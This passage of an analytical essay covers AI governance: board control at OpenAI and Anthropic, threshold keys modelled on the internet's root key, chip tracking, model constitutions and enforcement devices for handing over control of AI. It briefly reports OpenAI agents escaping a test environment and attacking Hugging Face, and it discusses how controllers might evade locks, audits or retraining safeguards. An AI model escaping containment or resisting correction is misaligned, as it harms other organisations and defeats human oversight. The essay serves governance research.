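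The agreement is already being tested. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical audit of the agreement's first year, reports that California's attorney general opened an investigation of the incident. His office has also confirmed that it is still investigating OpenAI, according to Bracy's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). An enforcer that monitors a company continuously is more useful than one that stops after approving a restructuring.

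### Nine people on two boards

The Foundation formally controls the company, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. A majority of the Foundation's directors is six, so the two who are not on the company's board would need the votes of at least four who are to remove anyone from it.

To separate the two boards, the attorneys general required only that the Foundation have, within a year, one director besides Kolter who did not sit on the company's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's trust, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Two finance executives who had joined in July took seats on both boards.

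There is a case for some overlap, because directors who know the company well can judge its proposals, while a completely separate board might end up like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. But the overlapping directors have two duties that can conflict. Not For Private Gain doubts that even well-informed directors acting in good faith could consistently keep them apart. The agreement addresses this with annual training, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide.

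Some directors also have money at stake. *OpenAI Report Card* lists more than $2 billion of Altman's personal investments in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Such interests make independent oversight more important, though they don't prove that anyone has made a bad decision.

Investors can now remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes follow ownership and the Foundation votes its 26% against a dismissal, the others need about 90% of the remaining shares. Bracy points out, though, that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still appoint the board through its Class N shares. It would then lose its best protection against other shareholders who wanted to remove the directors it chose. This may soon matter more, because in June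 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, as Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

The safety committee's power is also hard to assess from outside. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that fully describes the committee's authority, and Bracy notes that the company's articles do not define "safety and security decisions". Under OpenAI's own rules, the chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can then intervene, but its members are part-time directors who depend on the company for most of their information.

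It can clearly halt a release, but it is less clear whether it could stop OpenAI from using a model only internally, for instance to do AI research. A developer might gain most of its power that way, well before releasing the model.

### What happened when the guardians acted

The old OpenAI board had stronger formal powers than either of these bodies has today. The nonprofit managed the commercial business directly, and most of the nonprofit's directors had no shares in the business. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety.

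One possible lesson from OpenAI is that the directors were too weak, because staff and investors could reverse their decision. The law professor Jesse Fried draws nearly the opposite lesson in a paper that Fortune (2026) covered. He argues that directors who guard a company's mission and answer to nobody can harm investors and the mission. He thinks the attempt to increase safety at OpenAI ended up reducing it. He adds that today's directors are "not really constrained any more" than those of 2023, though he does not expect them to do anything drastic soon. He says Altman selected the current board.

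Both lessons could be right. Guardians who answer to no one can act rashly, and nobody has much reason to defend them afterwards because they represent no one. OpenAI's staff had shares, careers and a popular leader to protect. The directors held power in the public's name, but the public had no organisation that could have taken the directors' side in the few days before Altman returned. An elected assembly might make worse technical decisions than five trustees, but it would have voters who might defend it.

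Anthropic's trustees would face a similar test if the directors they elect tried to dismiss Dario Amodei. They have some advantages over OpenAI's old board. Their powers are in a public filing that investors accepted when they bought shares, and Amazon and Google have no votes on general matters. But suppliers could still apply pressure through their contracts, employees could leave, and the founders would hold half the votes.

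In such a dispute, a Delaware judge can decide fairly quickly who a company's rightful directors are. Putting the ruling into effect would then depend on people such as staff, who would have to accept the new managers, and data-centre owners, who would have to take instructions from them. A chief executive who controlled access to AI systems that did most of the company's work might be able to ignore the new directors for long enough to make the ruling irrelevant. A trust would be much safer against this if it also held some of the technical means of control.

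### From one small group to another

The same five questions show where the power has gone:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors? | The trust appoints four, the founders three | The Foundation appoints all of them |
| Who can change the arrangement? | Normally the board and the founders together, or possibly the founders and employees | The company with the Foundation's consent, after notice to California |
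| Who can sue to enforce it? | The company and large, long-standing shareholders | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| What triggers a further transfer? | The departure of five founders | Nothing, unless the Foundation gives up its special shares |
| Who receives the power? | Up to five trustees, who choose their successors | 11 directors, who choose theirs |

Seven founders and at most five trustees can together elect every director at Anthropic, and 11 people can do so at OpenAI. The public cannot appoint these people, remove them or take them to court. Neither company reaches level 3 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, because no public process can bind it.

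Setting money aside for the public does not give the public control either. Anthropic's public benefit fund holds Class N shares, which carry no votes. The people the OpenAI Foundation's money is meant for have no vote on how the Foundation spends it. The Foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The slow start is understandable, since the restructuring took place only in October.

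These arrangements still do some good. Anthropic's founders would find it harder to abandon the company's mission than a single founder with all the votes would, and OpenAI cannot lawfully remove its nonprofit without notifying a public official first. Anthropic also kept its promise to transfer the right to elect most of its board, roughly on time and while the company was becoming much more valuable, which few controllers have done. Unlike most shareholders, the trustees have no financial reason to give the power back.

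The trust could also become a step towards a wider handover. The trustees choose their successors by majority vote, so three of them could agree to appoint people nominated by a randomly selected citizens' assembly, starting with the vacant fifth seat. This might not require a change to the charter, although the unpublished agreements could restrict it. Until the rules required the trustees to continue, the public would depend on a few trustees not changing their minds.

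## Technical devices that could bind a controller of AI

Anthropic's trustees can replace most of the company's directors, but they have no technical means of stopping its computers from running a model. Technical devices might give recipients that power directly, so they would not have to wait for a court or rely on staff to obey them. A few such devices already protect other systems, but many exist only as proposals. How well a device supports a promise depends on what it would prevent, who could check it and how the controller could get around it.

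### Keys that several people must use together

A threshold scheme divides a secret key among *n* holders so that any *k* of them, but no fewer, can use it together. In a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is a point on a curve, and each holder gets another point on the same curve. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and more complicated curves need more points. Anyone with *k* points can reconstruct the curve and find the key, but anyone with fewer learns nothing about it.

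Suppose a company encrypts a model's weights and divides the key among nine people, any five of whom can use it. Five of them would have to collude to misuse the model. Five could also block its use, because the other four would be too few. In general, *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block:

| Holders needed to use the key | Holders needed to block its use | Shares that can go missing safely |
|---|---|---|
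| 3 of 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | 2 |

A higher threshold protects better against collusion, but it also means a smaller group can halt everything, either deliberately or by losing its shares.

The choice of holders matters as much as the threshold. If the controller appoints four of the nine, it needs to win over only one more. If the holders instead act independently and each has a 10% chance of giving in to a bribe or threat, the chance that at least five give in is about 1 in 1,100. If each has a 40% chance, that chance rises to more than 1 in 4. These figures understate the risk if the holders all work for one company or live in one country, since the same order could reach all of them on the same day.

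### The internet's root key

The internet's naming system has used threshold schemes since 2010. The root zone carries digital signatures that let computers check that nobody has tampered with it, and these signatures depend on a single root key. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, staff and outside representatives usually meet four times a year to use this key. They sign a set of working keys with it, and those keys protect the root zone for three months.

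Public Technical Identifiers, the ICANN company that runs IANA, keeps the root key at secure sites in California and Virginia. The devices that hold it have no network connection and can destroy the key if they detect tampering, as APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), staff can activate these devices only if three of seven outside officers take part. Another seven people hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and five of them are needed to recover it. None of these people may be affiliated with ICANN, Public Technical Identifiers or Verisign. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the seven recovery holders under six countries, including China, New Zealand and Trinidad and Tobago.

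These rules make it hard for anyone to use the key secretly, but the operator owns the buildings. The officers' electronic cards stay there in safe deposit boxes, and the officers take home only the box keys. According to slides by IANA (2020), staff had drilled open the boxes of two officers who resigned. When the pandemic prevented travel in April 2020, staff considered drilling three more, The Register reported. Four officers sent in their box keys instead, and staff stood in for them at the ceremony, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020).

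A critic had pointed out on a mailing list that staff could carry out any operation without the representatives, and that doing so would damage trust. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, replied for IANA that confidence did not depend on the representatives alone, because anyone could watch and an outside firm audited the process. Both had a point, since the ceremony mainly ensures that people would notice a breach. That prospect strongly deters an organisation that depends on network operators' trust, but it might not deter a controller with a decisive strategic advantage.

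Recipients of an AI model would therefore need to control some of the buildings and machines as well as the keys. In 2008, the US government was considering how to sign the root zone. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, one of the options, would have divided the key among several operators so that no single organisation held all of it. Such a system is harder to repair in a crisis. Spreading roles around the world is meant to prevent collusion, but IANA's slides describe it as "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from a pandemic.

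### Copies made before the lock

A controller who divides the key to a model may have kept an unlocked copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The controller can show everyone the locked copy but cannot prove that no unlocked copy exists.

The root key has an advantage over an AI model because people can stop trusting an old key. ICANN switched to a new root key on 11 October 2026 and plans to revoke the old one in January, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. After that, a stolen copy of the old key will be nearly useless, whereas a stolen copy of a model would still work.

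IANA staff must also treat a new key as compromised, and never put it into use, if they lose track of a copy while moving it between sites. IANA can follow this rule because a new key costs almost nothing to make. A company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model would be much less willing to discard it after losing track of a copy.

Recipients would be safer if they guarded a new model from the first day of training, in a data centre they helped to control. Any secret copy of an older model would then become less important over time, unless the controller used it to build a rival. Even a well-guarded model has to be decrypted to run. If five key holders decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer can copy them and run the model without the holders' consent from then on.

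### Chips that check what they run

Some AI chips can already keep data encrypted while they work on it and issue a signed statement of what software they have loaded. This technology, called confidential computing, mainly protects customers who rent other people's machines. Recipients could use it to check that a data centre was running an approved model. But researchers showed in 2025 that a person with physical access to a machine could defeat leading versions with less than $1,000 of equipment, and a controller has physical access to its own machines.

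Chips that enforce an agreement against their owner's wishes are still at the research stage. Patell and Guest discuss one design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which could stop chips from producing AI systems with certain dangerous abilities. They cite an estimate that the technology may take several years to develop.

Recipients could combine such chips with shared keys. A hash is a short number computed from a model's weights, and changing a single weight produces a different hash. The chips could block any model unless five of the nine key holders had signed its hash. A controller that secretly retrained the model could not then run the new version in that data centre. It would need other chips, so the recipients would also have to know where the controller's chips were.

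### Finding a training run that nobody has declared

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed plan for tracking chips. The plan is meant to stop countries from building superintelligence before they know how to control it, but recipients could use similar checks to stop a controller from training a successor without their consent.

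The plan would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips at these sites. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips, which still have to be developed, might later allow fewer inspections.

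If each chip can do about 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about five years to reach the banned level, so the 16-chip limit makes sense. But 1,000 hidden chips, worth about $31 million, would reach it in a month. Better training methods can also produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, so the limits would have to fall over time.

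At a known data centre, inspectors can measure electricity use, examine the chips and compare the centre's work with what the operator has declared. Proving that no secret model exists is harder, because they would have to search everywhere else. Scher and colleagues propose using sales records, power data, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The search is easier because few companies can make advanced chips, but chips sold before the agreement would be harder to trace.

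A search could prove that a secret project exists, but a search that found nothing would only make one less likely. Suppose the recipients think there is a one-in-five chance that the controller has a hidden project, and that a search would find such a project 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance is still about 5%. A second search that also found nothing would reduce it to about 1%, but only if that search still had an 80% chance of finding a project hidden well enough to escape the first.

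A government can order searches of a company on its territory. But when the government itself is the controller, inspectors need its permission, and it can withdraw that permission as its power grows. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that relies on the United States and China each wanting to check the other, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Rules written into the model

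Developers also try to train models to refuse to help with a seizure of power. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a document it calls a constitution. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The document compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. It also lists a handful of things Claude must never do, including helping with an extreme and illegitimate seizure of military, economic or social control.

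The constitution also gives Claude tests of legitimacy, such as whether somebody gained power by a fair process, whether courts or elections can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. A founder who openly ordered Claude to help dissolve an elected assembly would probably fail these tests. But a founder can also renege by delaying the handover. Drafting a memo on why a vote should wait six months looks like ordinary legal work, and a model that refused all such work would be useless to an honest company.

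OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), listed red lines, including a commitment that its models should never facilitate severe harms such as crimes against humanity. OpenAI also promised not to let people use the models to erode participation in civic life. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), it opposed concentrating control of AI in a few hands.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

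OpenAI's updated Model Spec is founded on faithfulness to human intent, including the intentions of OpenAI, developers and users, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026). It also values human agency, which OpenAI describes as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This gives a model a reason not to help anyone dominate others. If OpenAI's leaders asked a model to help them keep power, its response would depend largely on how it weighed these two values. According to the same report, OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec.

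Both companies write their own rules. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. It can therefore change the text and train the next model on the new version. A rule in a finished model can restrain an executive who types in an improper request, but the company can still remove that rule by retraining the model.

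In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to resist retraining or replacement, even if Anthropic begins to behave very badly. In that case, Claude should stop helping, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or copy itself elsewhere. Anthropic has good reason to ask this, because it cannot yet be sure that training has given Claude the values it intended.

Removing a rule can also be cheap, as researchers showed with Llama 2, and would take far less computing power than the limits proposed by Scher and colleagues allow. Developers keep some models without the usual refusals so they can test for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models. A controller who planned to renege might therefore already have a model that would help.

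Outside auditors could make rule changes harder to hide. They could read any new rules before training began, examine the training data for signs of a hidden loyalty, and test how the model responded to improper requests from someone posing as the chief executive. They could then record the model's fingerprint and check that the version in use matches it. Auditors would also need access to models that the company used only internally, since a controller could use those to keep power.

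Patell and Guest suggest similar protections for government systems, including a public process for changing a model's specification and audits whenever somebody removes a guarantee. Such checks would probably catch a careless controller more easily than a determined one. Nobody can reliably determine a model's loyalties from its weights, and tests cannot cover every situation. The recipients would also need a way to act on a bad report, such as refusing to sign the fingerprint. Audits left to the companies' own boards, as in the White House commitment, would help little if a board were involved in the misconduct.

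### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest discuss stronger devices that a state could use to reassure its rivals, though they regard most of them as speculative. Each could be adapted to a handover:

| Device | What it would do | Who would have to check it | How the controller could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | Put valuable assets with an outsider, who keeps or destroys them after a breach | The outsider | Take the assets back, or stop needing them |
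| Active shield | Allow a weapon to work only in response to an attack | Everyone the weapon could threaten | Fake an attack, or build an ordinary weapon |
| Automatic degradation | Lock or destroy important assets after a breach | Whoever controls the evidence of a breach | Suppress the evidence, or build replacements |
| Foreclosure guarantee | Make a breach impossible | Everyone who relies on it | Build a system without the guarantee |

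An escrow deposit deters a controller from reneging only if the controller's expected loss is at least as large as the gain. Suppose a controller would gain 50 by reneging, and the outsider has a 60% chance of seizing the deposit before the controller can recover it. The deposit must then be worth at least 83 to the controller. If AI doubles the gain, the deposit must be worth at least 167.

Patell and Guest suggest depositing AI chips in a foreign country, where the controller could keep using them remotely. Chips may hold their deterrent value better than cash, because a controller that AI had made rich would still need computing capacity. But chips age quickly, and the controller could build new data centres at home. A powerful state might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to act before the host could destroy them.

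Choosing when to return the deposit is also difficult, because a state that promises restraint could attack the day after getting it back. A handover makes this easier, because the outsider can return the deposit once the recipients have actual control, when the controller has much less left to renege on. Until then, the recipients also have to trust the host country, which might be tempted to keep the chips.

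The engineer Eric Drexler proposed active shields in 1987. An active shield would have to restrain its owner, unlike the locks governments already put on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, which restrain individual officers but not the government itself. Rivals would need to inspect the shield, and neither side could have a way to fool its sensors. Most of the owner's weapons would also have to be active shields.

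As part of a handover, a controller might accept security systems that could defend its data centres but not attack anyone. But it is hard to decide what counts as an attack. A controller who had missed the handover deadline might describe the recipients' attempt to enter the data centre as an attack. A simpler rule, such as a limit on where a weapon can operate, would be easier to check and harder to manipulate but would prevent fewer attacks.

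Patell and Guest compare automatic degradation to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Their return was automatic, but enforcement still depended on governments, and Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions.

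A lock on a data centre would depend less on such cooperation. The chips could need a new permission every 90 days, signed by five of the nine holders, so that a controller that missed a deadline would gradually lose the use of its machines. The root key already works a little like this, because each of its signatures is valid for at most 21 days and somebody has to keep making new ones. But a false alarm could shut down systems that hospitals or power companies relied on. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 20 years would be about 18%. Temporary locks are therefore safer than destruction, though they deter less.

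### The problem of the next model

A foreclosure guarantee would go further than a penalty by removing the controller's ability to renege. Developers could try to build AI systems that lack the skills needed to seize power, or that have those skills but never use them for this purpose. Patell and Guest think current methods can't do either reliably. General skills are also hard to separate from dangerous ones. A system that only did ordinary science could still invent something its owner turned into a weapon.

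Even a perfect guarantee in one model would not cover its successors. A controller could honour every restriction on an old model while training an unrestricted one, much as the United States got around Intelsat. One answer is for each system to refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same guarantee. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing the guarantee on intact, the guarantee would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. At 99%, the chance would be about 90%. Ten generations might not take long once AI systems do much of the research.

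The controller could also build the successor with human researchers or an older model without such a guarantee. Patell and Guest suggest that an automatic penalty could cover attempts to build unrestricted systems, so that a secret training run would lock the controller's existing machines, though somebody would first have to detect the run.

### Binding too firmly

A device that nobody can undo will also preserve mistakes. The American constitution of 1787 protected slavery, and if its drafters had been able to enforce their original text by machine for ever, nobody could have passed the amendment that abolished slavery in 1865. A permanent AI agreement could similarly fix voting shares that no longer made sense by 2060. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists rigid and mistaken commitments among the dangers of advanced AI agents. It suggests research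 on keeping humans in the loop and limiting the power to make commitments.

The same tools could also help a controller who wanted to keep power. Chips that ran only approved models would protect a founder's rule if the founder controlled five of the nine keys, and a model that could never abandon its principles might have terrible ones. Patell and Guest also worry that if an actor is known to be able to bind itself, others may pressure it to make commitments it should refuse.

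Training a model to enforce a handover permanently could make its mistakes impossible to correct. Suppose a developer trains a model to defend the handover against everyone, including the developer, but the training goes slightly wrong and the model treats the lawful election of new trustees as a seizure of power. Engineers can correct the mistake only if the model accepts retraining, but a controller could then use the same process to stop it defending the handover. Patell and Guest point out that many researchers consider the ability to change an AI system's goals essential for preventing accidents, and a permanent guarantee would deliberately weaken that ability.

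It is probably better to keep models correctable and require several people to approve each correction. With nine keyholders, any three might be able to pause a model, while a new version might need five approvals and a change to the basic rules might need seven. Pausing should be easiest because a dangerous fault may need a quick response. To prevent three people from using an indefinite pause as leverage over everyone else, a pause could lapse after two weeks unless five keyholders confirmed it.

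The basic rules could also expire every ten years unless the holders renewed them, provided that power did not return to the old controller if they failed to agree. An elected caretaker could run the system until they agreed, but would have no right to train a replacement for it. This would be weaker than a permanent lock, since seven corrupt holders could rewrite everything, but honest successors would have a chance to repair the damage.
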